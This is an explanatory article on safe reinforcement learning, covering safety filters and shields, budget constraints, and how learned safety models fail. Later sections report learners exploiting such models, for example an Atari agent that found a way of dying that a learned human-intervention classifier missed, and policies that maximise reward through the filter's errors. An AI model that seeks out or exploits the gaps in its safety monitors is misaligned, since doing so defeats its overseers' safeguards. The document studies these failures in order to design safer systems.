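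These probabilities are conditional on the robot never falling, so they are optimistic in the same way as a model trained only on safe recordings. If the emergency controller can guarantee safety, Λ is 1, and the probabilities are no longer optimistic while that controller protects the robot.

Lin and colleagues prove that the safety values converge when the system has finitely many states, and that the task values do too if they stay bounded. After training, the method had no chance of a violation within 60 decisions in a 5-by-5 grid or in a 170-state version of a Safety Gym driving task, while two Lagrangian methods still had high violation rates. But in both tests, one of the emergency controller's two options, "Shield", blocked every unsafe move by design, so the controller only had to learn to keep Shield on. The driving task also doesn't meet the proof's conditions, and the team evaluated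 finished and partly trained policies without counting violations during exploration.

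## When separate learning loses no reward, and when it does

Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that a task policy trained behind a safety filter can earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails, even though the filter takes choices away from it. The filter must be perfect in a sense they define. If the short route past the stairs is unsafe, every safe robot gives up the extra parcels it could have delivered that way, but such a filter need not reduce the reward any further.

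### The theorem and its proof

The safe set Ω contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. An action is safe in state s if every state it could lead to, however unlikely, lies in Ω. A *perfect filter* φ takes the state and the proposed action a, and returns the action that the robot carries out. It has two properties:

- φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
- If a is already safe, then φ(s, a) = a.

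Oh and colleagues then define a *filtered* decision process, in which the policy may propose any action, but the next state and the reward are those of φ(s, a). If the policy proposes speeding past the stairs, the learner gets the same next state and reward as if it had proposed taking the ramp.

The theorem has three parts:

1. **Safety.** Whatever the task policy proposes during training, the robot never leaves Ω.
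2. **Convergence.** A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with fixed rules, discounting and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. **Optimality.** If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process, then running it through the same filter comes within ε of the best safe return in the real one.

The first part follows by induction. The robot starts in Ω, and every action it carries out is safe, so it stays in Ω. For the second part, φ never changes and the rewards stay bounded, so the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process. Existing convergence proofs therefore apply if their own conditions hold, such as trying every action often enough.

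The third part compares two Bellman equations. With only safe actions allowed, the best return from s satisfies

V(s) = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ × E V(s′)]

In the filtered process it satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × E V(s′)]

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). As a runs through all the actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. The first property keeps it from producing any others, and the second ensures that it misses none. Both maxima therefore cover the same options, and the equations are identical. With γ below 1, such an equation has only one bounded solution, so the best returns are equal in every state. A policy's return in the filtered process also equals what the robot earns by running that policy through the filter, since the executed actions are the same.

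The argument for optimality holds under a slightly weaker condition than the one in the definition. A filter could replace some safe actions with others, as long as every safe action still resulted from some proposal.

### Checking it on a small graph

Suppose the parcel robot has four states, γ is 0.9, and a fallen robot earns nothing more.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
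| Depot | Wait | 1 | Depot |
| Depot | Drive out | 0 | Landing |
| Landing | Take the ramp | 4 | Depot |
| Landing | Speed past the stairs | 30 | Skidding |
| Skidding | Anything | 0 | Fallen |

Skidding always leads to a fall, so the safe set contains only the depot and the landing, even though skidding is not itself a failure. The filter's only change is to replace speeding with the ramp at the landing.

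The best safe plan is to go back and forth between the depot and the landing. Its values satisfy V(depot) = 0.9 × V(landing) and V(landing) = 4 + 0.9 × V(depot), which gives 18.9 at the depot and 21.1 at the landing. Waiting forever is worth 10. In the filtered process, both proposals at the landing lead to the ramp, so both are worth 21.1 and the maximum is unchanged.

The two proposals earn the same reward, so a fully trained policy may propose speeding every time. The designer therefore has to keep the filter on after training.

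### The driving experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the car drives to a target among four pillars inside a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall. Hitting the wall or a pillar is a failure.

Calculating a perfect filter is impractical here because the car's observations contain 72 numbers in one task and 40 in the other. The team used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and an estimate of safety, then built two filters from them. The *value filter* overrides the task policy when the estimate falls below a threshold. The *rollout filter* simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car nearly stops without a failure. A stopped car stays safe, so this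 check works even where the learned estimate is wrong.

The task policy learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. The comparison methods were SAC without a filter, where each violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which aims to keep average violations within a budget. Each method had five runs, with 100,000 steps per run on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

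| Method | Violations during training | Final return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAC with rollout filter | Zero on both tasks | Level with plain SAC on Goal, highest on Circle |
| SAC with value filter | Some, but fewer than plain SAC or CPO | Level with plain SAC on both |
| Plain SAC | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | See above |
| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower; level with plain SAC after longer training |

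The zero count is good evidence for the safety part of the theorem, but it excludes the two million steps used to train the fallback policy, at least 13 times as many as were used to train the task policy.

The evidence for optimality is weaker, because nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks. Plain SAC is also an imperfect benchmark. It could choose any action the filtered learner could, so its lower return on Circle means it had not found its best policy. Safety and reward also seldom conflict here, since the circle lies inside the wall and a crash ends the episode. The sliding mass in the FAITH experiments was a harder test, because its reward was highest outside the safe region. On that task, a learned filter came within about half a percent of the optimal return.

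### What happens when the conditions fail

The theorem requires the largest possible safe set and a filter that never changes a safe action. Suppose a designer keeps the robot off the landing because it is close to the stairs. The best remaining plan is to wait at the depot, which is worth 10 instead of 18.9, and more training cannot recover the difference. But blocking a safe action loses no reward if the best safe plan doesn't use it. For example, blocking "wait" at the depot would leave the best return at 18.9.

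A filter that is too lax reduces safety instead. If it blocks only actions that lead directly to a fall, it permits speeding past the stairs, because speeding leads first to a skid. Once the robot is skidding, no action is safe. A good learner will learn to speed, since speeding is worth 30 and the ramp at most 28.3.

The designer of a learned filter must trade one error against the other. For the value filter, Oh and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and kept those with the highest return and the fewest violations, 0.4 on Goal and 0.1 on Circle. That choice used information about reward, so the separation was incomplete in this part of the experiment.

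The robot must also start inside the safe set, because no filter can guarantee the safety of a robot that starts outside it, such as one already in a skid. The safe set must also not be empty. If gusts of any strength were possible, however rare, every state would carry some risk and no robot could meet the requirement. The theorem therefore suits systems whose disturbances have known limits.

The theorem describes the end of training, but not how fast the agent learns. On Circle, the rollout filter sped up learning considerably, probably because the car spent less time crashing. The gain was smaller on Goal, where the direct path is often clear.

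### Why a budget on average breaks the separation

Under a "no failure ever" constraint, whether an action is acceptable depends only on where it can lead, but when failures only have to stay within a budget on average, it also depends on what the policy does elsewhere.

Suppose the parcel robot starts each shift at entrance A or entrance B, with equal probability. Each entrance has a shortcut with a cost of 1, and the average cost per shift must not exceed 0.5. Taking the shortcut adds 10 to the reward at A and 3 at B. The best policy takes it only at A, for an average gain of 5. But a designer who has to fix the rule before learning the rewards cannot know which entrance to favour.

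| Rule fixed in advance | Average cost | Gain if A pays 10 and B pays 3 | Gain if A pays 3 and B pays 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow the shortcut at A only | 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Allow it at B only | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Allow it half the time at each | 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Allow it always | 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

No rule of this kind stays within budget and earns 5 in both cases. The even split is best for a designer guarding against the worse case, and it gives up 35% of the reward.

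Separate cost estimates remain useful here, because the policy only needs a Lagrange multiplier to weigh them against reward. With any multiplier between 3 and 10, the policy takes the shortcut at A but not at B. The right multiplier depends on the rewards, however, so whoever sets it has to consider both reward and cost. If the shortcuts gained 1 and 2 instead, the multiplier would have to lie between 1 and 2.

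Another approach keeps the safety rule free of rewards but gives the task learner more to decide. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does this with a limit on the probability of breaking a rule. At each step, the learner chooses an action and a *violation budget* for each possible next state. The filter, which the paper calls a shield, accepts the choice if the average of the next budgets does not exceed the current budget and no state's budget is below the smallest risk attainable from that state.

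If each shortcut in the example counts as a violation and the limit is 0.5, the learner can assign a budget of 1 to A and 0 to B before the shift starts. The average is 0.5, so the shield accepts these budgets and the robot earns 5. If the rewards were swapped, the learner would swap the budgets, and the shield would not need to change.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield accepts meets the limit and that, under mild conditions, the shield permits a policy nearly as good as any that meets the limit. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) earlier gave similar guarantees for environments with known probabilities. Their shield separates safety from reward less fully than Oh and colleagues' method does, because the task policy has to track the violation budget and decide how to use it.

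### A budget in every episode

When the budget applies to each episode, a designer can get the full separation back by adding the remaining budget to the state. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, work this out for a budget d that every episode must meet. The remaining budget z starts at d, and after each step it becomes

new z = (z − cost) / γ_c

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. At γ_c = 1, the setting in all their tests, this is plain subtraction. Once z is negative, a large fixed penalty replaces the task's normal reward. They prove that the enlarged problem has an ordinary Bellman equation, so standard algorithms apply. If the penalty is infinite and the best policy still has a finite score, that policy is also the best one that meets the budget with probability 1.

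Overspending is now a failure state, z < 0, which the agent must never enter. The safe set consists of the pairs (s, z) from which some policy can guarantee that the remaining costs will not exceed z. A perfect filter for this set needs no information about reward, and Oh and colleagues' theorem applies to the enlarged problem if the theorem's other conditions hold. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* makes a similar split by adding a barrier term to each action's value, which is 0 if the policy can still meet the budget and minus infinity if not. The best barrier has its own Bellman equation, and a larger budget never makes a safe action unsafe.

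Suppose the parcel robot has a budget of 2, and each pass by the stairs uses 1. A pass gains one parcel in the morning and three in the afternoon. The filter allows passes until z reaches 0, and the task policy learns to save them for the afternoon. The task policy needs z as an input to do this, but the filter does not need to compare mornings with afternoons.

Sootla and colleagues tested removing that input, z. When balancing a double pendulum, the policy without z left much of its budget unused and performed considerably worse. Removing z did little harm on a single pendulum that always started near the same position, because the remaining budget at any given moment was similar across episodes.

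Sootla and colleagues' method trains a single policy on the penalised reward, so it does not separate safety from reward. It also still breaks the constraint during training. On the pendulum tasks, its finished policies stayed within budget in every test episode, while Lagrangian methods and CPO met the limit on average but exceeded it in some episodes. On the double pendulum, both Lagrangian methods and CPO had learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others, much as the best policy does with entrances A and B. On the harder Safety Gym tasks, Sootla and colleagues' method also went over budget in a few episodes.

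Applying the budget to every episode instead of on average also changes what the robot may do. With a limit of 0.5 per shift, it can use neither shortcut and gains nothing, whereas an average budget of 0.5 allowed it to gain 5.

### Policies that keep triggering their filter

Engineers who add filters to existing controllers often see *chattering*, in which the controller repeatedly issues commands that would cross a limit and the filter repeatedly blocks them. The motion becomes jerky and task performance drops. This appears at first to contradict the theorem.

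In the small graph, separate learning loses reward if the ramp's reward is lowered from 4 to 0.5 and everything else stays the same. A policy trained without a filter learns to drive out and speed past the stairs for 30. If the designer then adds a perfect filter, the robot drives out, proposes to speed, has to take the ramp back to the depot instead, and drives out again. This loop is worth 2.4, while waiting at the depot is worth 10. A policy trained with the filter in place would have learned to wait, because driving out would have led only to the ramp's reward of 0.5.

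In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured the effect on a small quadrotor drone. The drone had to follow a figure of eight, but its position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so the filter would keep correcting a policy that tracked the path perfectly. At each step, the filter used a model of the drone to find the smallest correction that left a safe way to continue.

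One experiment compared ordinary PPO training with a version in which a safety filter corrected every action, the reward penalised the size of the correction, and each episode began in a state that the filter could certify as safe. After training, every policy flew with the filter on.

| Comparison | Return with the changes | Rate of change of the controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation, against plain PPO | Up to 7.3% higher | Up to 75% lower |
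| Simulation, against the best PPO with a penalty for violations | Up to 2.0% higher | Up to 7.8% lower |
| Real drone, against plain PPO | Up to 20% higher | Up to 35% lower |
| Real drone, against PPO with a penalty for violations | Up to 1.5% higher | 7% higher |

Plain PPO chattered badly, but a simple penalty for violations removed most of the chattering without any filter in training. Safety during learning is a stronger reason to train with the filter. In simulation, 0.22% of training steps with the filter broke a limit, compared with 82.8% for plain PPO and 67.0% for PPO with whichever penalty produced the fewest violations. Some violations remained with the filter because the team had softened the limits so that it could always find a solution. Filtered training also needed far fewer steps to reach a good return, although each step took five times as long in the main simulation.

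These results are compatible with the theorem, which applies only to policies that learn with the filter on. Oh and colleagues call such a policy "agnostic" to the filter because it needs no description of the filter's rules, but all of its experience passes through the filter. Plain PPO learned without the filter. In the drone tests, policies trained without the filter lost return when the team switched it on, while those trained with it did as well or better with it on.

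The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a trained policy will propose actions the filter needn't correct, since the two proposals at the landing earn the same return. Jerky control doesn't lower the return either, unless the reward measures it, and the drone's reward measured only the distance from the path. A penalty on corrections breaks such ties in favour of the safe proposal. In theory, the penalty doesn't reduce the best achievable return, because the best policy can propose the safe action directly and avoid it. In practice, the size of the penalty mattered, and a moderate one gave the highest return in simulation.

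Ties in reward can also slow learning. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose steering is safe up to 0.2 and the best value is 0. Proposals of 0.3 and 0.9 both become 0.2, so moving from 0.9 towards 0.3 doesn't increase the reward, even though 0.3 is closer to the best value. The researchers call this *action aliasing*. It harms learning more when the training signal passes back through the filter than when the filter is treated as part of the environment, although both approaches have the same best attainable values under mild assumptions. With suitable penalties, the first approach matched or beat the second in a range of environments.

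Aliasing may also explain an apparent disagreement in the literature. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) warns that a learner whose unsafe actions are rejected may miss the optimal policy even with perfect safety information. The theorem guarantees that the filter leaves the optimal policy available, and that an algorithm will reach it if its convergence conditions hold. A neural network trained for a limited time may not meet those conditions.

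### Filters estimated from data

A perfect filter requires knowing which outcomes are impossible, which data alone cannot establish. If the robot passes the stairs 1,000 times without falling, a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of a fall still extends to about 0.37%. Methods that build a filter from data therefore only limit the probability of failure, and that limit holds only with a stated confidence.

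Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from a fixed dataset. They estimate the probability of each transition and put a margin around it:

η = √(ln(2/δ′) / 2N)

N is the number of times that action was taken in that state in the data. δ′ is the permitted chance of error, δ, divided by the number of transitions in the model. For each action, the program then finds the highest probability of failure that the margins allow, assuming the safest behaviour afterwards. The shield permits the action if that probability is below a threshold θ.

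Suppose the model has 100 transitions and δ is 0.1, so δ′ is 0.001. In the records, 5% of passes by the stairs ended in a fall, and θ is 0.2. After 100 passes, the margin is 0.195 and the worst-case probability of a fall is 0.245, so the shield blocks the route. After 1,000 passes, the margin is 0.062 and the worst case is 0.112, so the shield permits it. With little data, the shield is too strict, and the agent loses the reward it could have earned by taking the route.

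Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield permits also meets the threshold in the real environment. The proof assumes that the unsafe states and possible transitions are known, and that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. If a state has no such action, their program permits the actions closest to the threshold, and the guarantee no longer holds.

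The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the shield doesn't count risks the robot has already taken. Suppose an action fails 10% of the time and otherwise returns the robot to the same place, from which it could finish safely. With θ at 0.2, the shield permits this action every time. Over ten attempts, the robot has a 65% chance of failing. Galesloot and colleagues leave out past risk to keep the calculation manageable. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' violation budgets and RECREG's allowances for each step both track it.

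In tests on four benchmarks, each repeated 1,000 times, the shield improved two offline learning algorithms most when data were scarce. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a slippery grid with holes, the shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With plenty of data, shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well. Every unsafe state in these benchmarks carried a negative reward, so the results do not rule out that shielding reduces reward in other tasks.

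Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also tested their shield with probabilities estimated from samples. When the number of samples was small or moderate, shields that treated the estimates as exact frequently broke the safety limit. Shields that allowed for uncertainty in the estimates met the limit, and as the number of samples grew, their reward approached that of a shield given the true probabilities. With too few samples, the team sometimes could not construct a shield that allowed for this uncertainty.

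They also bound the reward lost through estimation. If the numerical calculation is exact and the model contains the true probabilities, one version of the bound is

2B × ηH / (κ + ηH)

Here B is the largest possible return, and η is now the largest error in the model's probabilities. H bounds the expected number of steps before the outcome is settled, and κ is the margin by which the safest policy exceeds the required safety level. If B is 20 parcels, H is 10 and κ is 0.1, the bound is 20 parcels when η is 0.01, which rules nothing out, and falls to 3.6 parcels when η is 0.001. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing η tenfold takes about a hundred times as much data.

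Collecting the data while the robot learns raises a further difficulty. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probabilities during exploration and recompute the shield from them. They must decide when to recompute it and how much risk to accept for better estimates. Each new shield also changes the problem the task policy is learning to solve, whereas Oh and colleagues' convergence result requires a fixed filter.

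## What happens when a reward learner trains against an imperfect safety model

Every learned safety model makes mistakes. The main argument against separating it from reward learning is that the reward learner searches for unsafe actions the model wrongly allows, and can find them.

Suppose the parcel robot has 1,000 possible actions in some state, 100 of them unsafe. Its filter permits all 900 safe actions and blocks all but one of the unsafe ones, so it classifies 99.9% of the actions correctly. A robot that picks at random among the 901 permitted actions takes the unsafe one 0.11% of the time. But if that action earns the most reward, a robot that has learned to maximise reward takes it every time.

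| How the robot chooses | Unsafe choices without the filter | Unsafe choices with the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 10% | 0.11% |
| By reward, where every unsafe action pays more than any safe one | 100% | 100% |
| By reward, where a safe action pays best | 0% | 0% |

The filter makes random choice about 90 times safer but makes no difference to either reward-maximising robot. An error rate measured under random choice therefore gives a useful bound only for policies that stay close to random, not for optimised policies in general. If a policy takes each permitted action at most k times as often as random choice would, its unsafe rate is at most k × 0.11%. An untrained policy may have a k near 1, but a policy that always picks the same action has a k of 901, which raises the bound to 100%.

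A robot exploring at random would soon find the missed action. It would choose that action once in 901 tries on average, so a million visits to that state would include about 1,100 unsafe choices. What the robot does after that depends on the reward, so this objection matters most on tempting tasks, where unsafe actions are rewarded.

In the diabetes test of Fiorino's Safety Transformer, the reward penalised every unsafe reading, but the unsafe rate still rose from 0.79% under random choice to 0.94% during training, possibly because random doses partly cancel out over time, while a learner repeats the doses it favours. This small rise does not indicate what would happen if the reward favoured unsafe readings.

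Zhang and colleagues' sliding-mass test of FAITH is more informative, because unsafe behaviour can earn more reward there. When they halved the filter's maximum penalty on predicted harm, 99.99% of episodes were still safe, but at a quarter of the full penalty, the task policy was unsafe in almost every episode because that earned more reward. Yet when they trained a new policy behind the frozen, full-strength filter, it was almost never unsafe. Exploitation is therefore not inevitable, at least in a simple system whose state is just two numbers.

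### A learned model of human interventions

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a learned filter on three Atari games. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched a slowed-down game and blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe. The program replaced each blocked action with a safe one and penalised the learner. The team then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and had it supervise the remaining 12 to 24 hours of play.

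| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result under the Blocker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Learners without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the supervised learners also played well. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But that agent had trained in a modified game, so it was probably better at reaching the zone than at finding the Blocker's mistakes.

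Road Runner was harder because its catastrophes were more varied and because the player could score more by dying at the right time and repeating an easy part of the game than by moving on. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for most of the run. After about 16 million frames, the learner found a way of dying that the Blocker did not detect, and the death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight.

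The reward record helps distinguish this failure from ordinary errors. Deaths had briefly spiked several times before, but the reward fell during those spikes, so the learner had no incentive to repeat them. In the later failure, the deaths led to higher reward. Nobody had trained the learner to defeat the Blocker, but it found an error through random exploration, and the reward reinforced exploiting it. An evaluation that stopped after 10 million frames would have missed the problem.

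### New situations as the task policy improves

A safety model can also become less reliable even when its mistakes bring no reward, because a better task policy reaches different states. Suppose the parcel robot's filter errs on 0.1% of decisions in familiar states and 10% in unfamiliar ones. Early in training, the robot might spend 1% of its time in unfamiliar states, so the filter would err on about 0.2% of decisions. Once the robot is fast enough to serve new floors, it might spend 30% of its time in unfamiliar states, and the same filter would err on 3.1% of decisions, even though the robot has not looked for its errors.

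Saunders and colleagues recognised this problem, but it mostly did not arise in their games because the catastrophes could happen from the start. If a danger first appears on a later level, a person has to keep watching until the learner gets there. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, they estimated this would take at least a year.

The filter also changes where the robot goes. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) examines this for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. When a filter corrects such a robot, it can push the robot off the paths in its demonstrations and into states the task policy never trained on. The paper proposes collecting more varied demonstrations. Matching the new states exactly is generally infeasible because they depend on the policy, the filter and the environment together.

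Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a safety model can fail in unfamiliar states. Their safety filter learns inside a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images and predicts the result of each action. In one demonstration, the training data never showed a car entering a forbidden rectangle. When the world model simulated driving into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped to a safe position elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions would learn that the rectangle is harmless.

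### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

Seo and colleagues' answer is to count an unfamiliar prediction as a failure. They train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much the networks disagree:

u = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, u is zero, because the environment is random but the networks agree about it. If each confidently predicts a different outcome, u is large, which suggests a lack of data. The safety margin then becomes

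min(ℓ, κ × (ε − u))

Here ℓ is the ordinary margin (positive in safe states), κ is a scale factor, and ε is the threshold for unfamiliarity. The filter learns to keep the robot out of any state from which a negative margin is unavoidable, so it can intervene before the robot reaches unfamiliar states.

The team set ε with *conformal prediction*, a method for choosing thresholds from held-out data. They scored each held-out trajectory by a value near the top of its range of uncertainties. With 99 trajectories and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, ε is the 90th smallest score. A new trajectory of the same kind then has at most a 10% chance of scoring above ε. This limits false alarms on familiar trajectories, but not how many dangerous states the filter misses.

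The filter's ability to detect unsafe states depends heavily on the threshold ε. In a driving test where the data contained only safe trajectories, the filter identified 95% of unsafe states, but raising ε by 0.3 reduced that to 43%.

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each version ran from 1,000 starting positions.

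| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Ignores uncertainty | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Trained on successful runs only, with unfamiliar states counted as unsafe | 28% | 71% | 1% | 13.5% |
| Conservative training loss (CQL) | 33% | 63% | 4% | 2.3% |
| Conservative training loss (COMBO) | 41% | 47% | 12% | 54.8% |
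| Known failures and unfamiliar states both counted as unsafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 37.7% |

The filter that counted unfamiliar states as unsafe failed a third less often than the one that ignored uncertainty and succeeded slightly more often, but it replaced five times as many actions and left more runs unfinished. Another version, whose uncertainty measure combined randomness with lack of data, failed in only 18% of runs but ran out of time in 28%. The filter trained only on successful runs did little better than the one that ignored uncertainty, which is discouraging for methods that use only safe examples.

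The task policy in this experiment was fixed, and its own runs had supplied the 3,000 training trajectories, so the experiment did not test whether a learner would exploit the safety model's errors. A learner training behind the filter could search for states where all the networks make the same confident but wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can be wrong even in familiar situations, and they do not guarantee zero failures.

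### Pessimistic safety critics

Another approach is to make the safety model overestimate the danger of actions that the task policy chooses more often than they appear in the records. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the critic's training that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the records. If the policy takes an action 90% of the time in a given state, but the action makes up only 10% of the records from that state, the term pushes its estimated risk up in proportion to the difference, 0.8. As the records come to match the policy, this push disappears and the observed outcomes determine the estimate.

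This targets exploitation well, because a policy that exploits an error will favour an action with little supporting evidence. The program also checks each action before the robot carries it out. It redraws from the policy up to 100 times to find an action whose estimated risk is below a threshold, and if none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. This search adds a small hazard, because the lowest of 100 estimates is likely to be one of the critic's underestimates.

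The method is only partly decoupled, because the task policy also trains on the critic's estimates through a Lagrange multiplier. In five simulated tasks, including a robot arm pushing a block and a four-legged robot learning to walk, it had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods and earned similar or higher rewards. Stricter limits on the chance of failure reduced failures further but slowed reward learning. Even with a limit of zero, quite a few failures occurred early in training, before the critic was accurate.

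Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how far each update can move the policy, which gives the critic time to catch up. With high probability, they prove, each new policy's chance of failure is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here χ is the permitted chance of failure, ζ is sampling error, Δ is the critic's average overestimate and δ is the limit on each policy update. The largest change in expected future failures, in any state, from following the new policy for one step is ε_C. If γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 × ε_C, and the critic's overestimate subtracts 100 × Δ. The critic therefore has to overestimate by about 14 × ε_C on average to cancel the last term. Smaller updates reduce the overestimate required but slow down learning.

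In Seo and colleagues' test, training losses designed to be conservative did worse than ignoring uncertainty. This contrasts with Bharadhwaj and colleagues' results, possibly because their critic kept receiving new experience that could correct it, whereas Seo and colleagues' block-pulling filters learned from a fixed dataset.

### Looking for the errors first

A designer can also search for a filter's errors before the reward learner does. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, did this for a game in which two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The team first trained a filter against an opponent whose only goal was to make the robot fail, then froze the filter and trained the task policies with it in place.

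They compared this method with four ways of training a single policy for both safety and winning, then tested those policies with the filter added after training. In a second version of the game, one robot attacked and the other defended.

| Training | Equal roles: safe episodes | Equal roles: wins | Attack and defence: safe episodes | Attack and defence: wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behind the frozen filter | 90.0% | 76.5% | 87.9% | 77.5% |
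| Single policies, no filter | 65.3–84.2% | 37.2–56.0% | 46.9–69.7% | 22.3–68.1% |
| Single policies, filter added afterwards | 84.3–91.5% | 40.5–53.5% | 69.1–76.6% | 30.6–49.5% |

With equal roles, the policy trained behind the filter was about as safe as the best of the policies given the filter only after training, and in the attacking and defending game it was clearly safer. It should have been less safe than those policies if training behind the filter had mainly taught it to exploit the filter. In a small test against a person, the method stayed safe in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender.

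But an unsafe move loses the game, so the reward discouraged exploiting the filter here too. The filter still let through violations in 10% to 12% of episodes, despite being trained against a hostile opponent. That opponent controlled only its own movements and did not look for proposals from the robot's task policy that the filter would misjudge. Wu and colleagues prove a result for perfect filters and leave guarantees for imperfect ones as an open question.

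### Retraining on new data

Once a policy has exposed an error, the designer can correct it. After the early Blocker failed in Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes checking its 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes, then retrained it. Deaths fell 20-fold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Failures in a game do little harm, but in the real world exposing each error takes at least one accident, unless a person is watching and steps in.

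Watching gets more expensive as the learner gets safer. They calculate the human time needed as

time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempt × 120 attempts). Once the learner had mostly stopped attempting catastrophes, there were around 100,000 observations for each attempt, so collecting the same number of examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. Examples are therefore quickest to collect early in training, but these early examples may not cover the errors that a skilled policy finds later. FAITH keeps its early unsafe examples so that the safety model does not forget them, but it still needs new examples for new situations.

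Recent work tries to automate more of the supervision. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), an intervention agent decides when to take over from the task policy, what to do and when to hand back control. It learns online alongside the task policy, which lets the safety component adapt as the robot's behaviour changes. A person still has to catch whatever the agent misses.

### Whether coupled learners escape

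A single policy trained on both reward and cost still has this problem, because it is optimised against an estimate of cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) shows that such estimates tend to be too low when the learner tries to reduce cost. The update uses the lowest estimate among the next actions, which favours underestimates.

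Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 1, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.4. The lower estimate is 0.6 three times out of four, so it averages 0.8, which is below the true cost. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is 0.6 almost every time. The 2026 paper found this underestimation in constrained policy optimization and in Stooke's multiplier rule, both of which train a single policy. Its remedy is another form of pessimism: it remembers high-cost states the learner has visited and adds an extra cost there.

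A Lagrange multiplier cannot correct an estimate that misses a danger completely. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small counterexample with a cost budget of zero.

| Action | Reward | True cost | Estimated cost | Score with multiplier λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The policy takes the unsafe action, the real cost exceeds the budget, and λ rises. But the cost model estimates zero cost for both actions, so the penalty stays at zero however large λ becomes, and the unsafe action still scores higher. The system can detect every violation and still not learn which action to avoid. A separate filter that used the same cost model would make the same mistake.

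The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes underestimated costs from hazards that the designer left out of the cost. Even a perfect cost estimate misses those hazards, whether the design is coupled or decoupled.

Saunders and colleagues tested the coupled alternative by penalising learners for catastrophes without blocking the actions that caused them. These learners caused far fewer catastrophes than learners without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Even after the learner had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker stopped the same lapses from causing harm because it did not change as the task policy learned.

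The constrained decision transformer avoids one part of the problem because it has no cost estimate to exploit. RCDT reintroduces that risk by using learned estimates.

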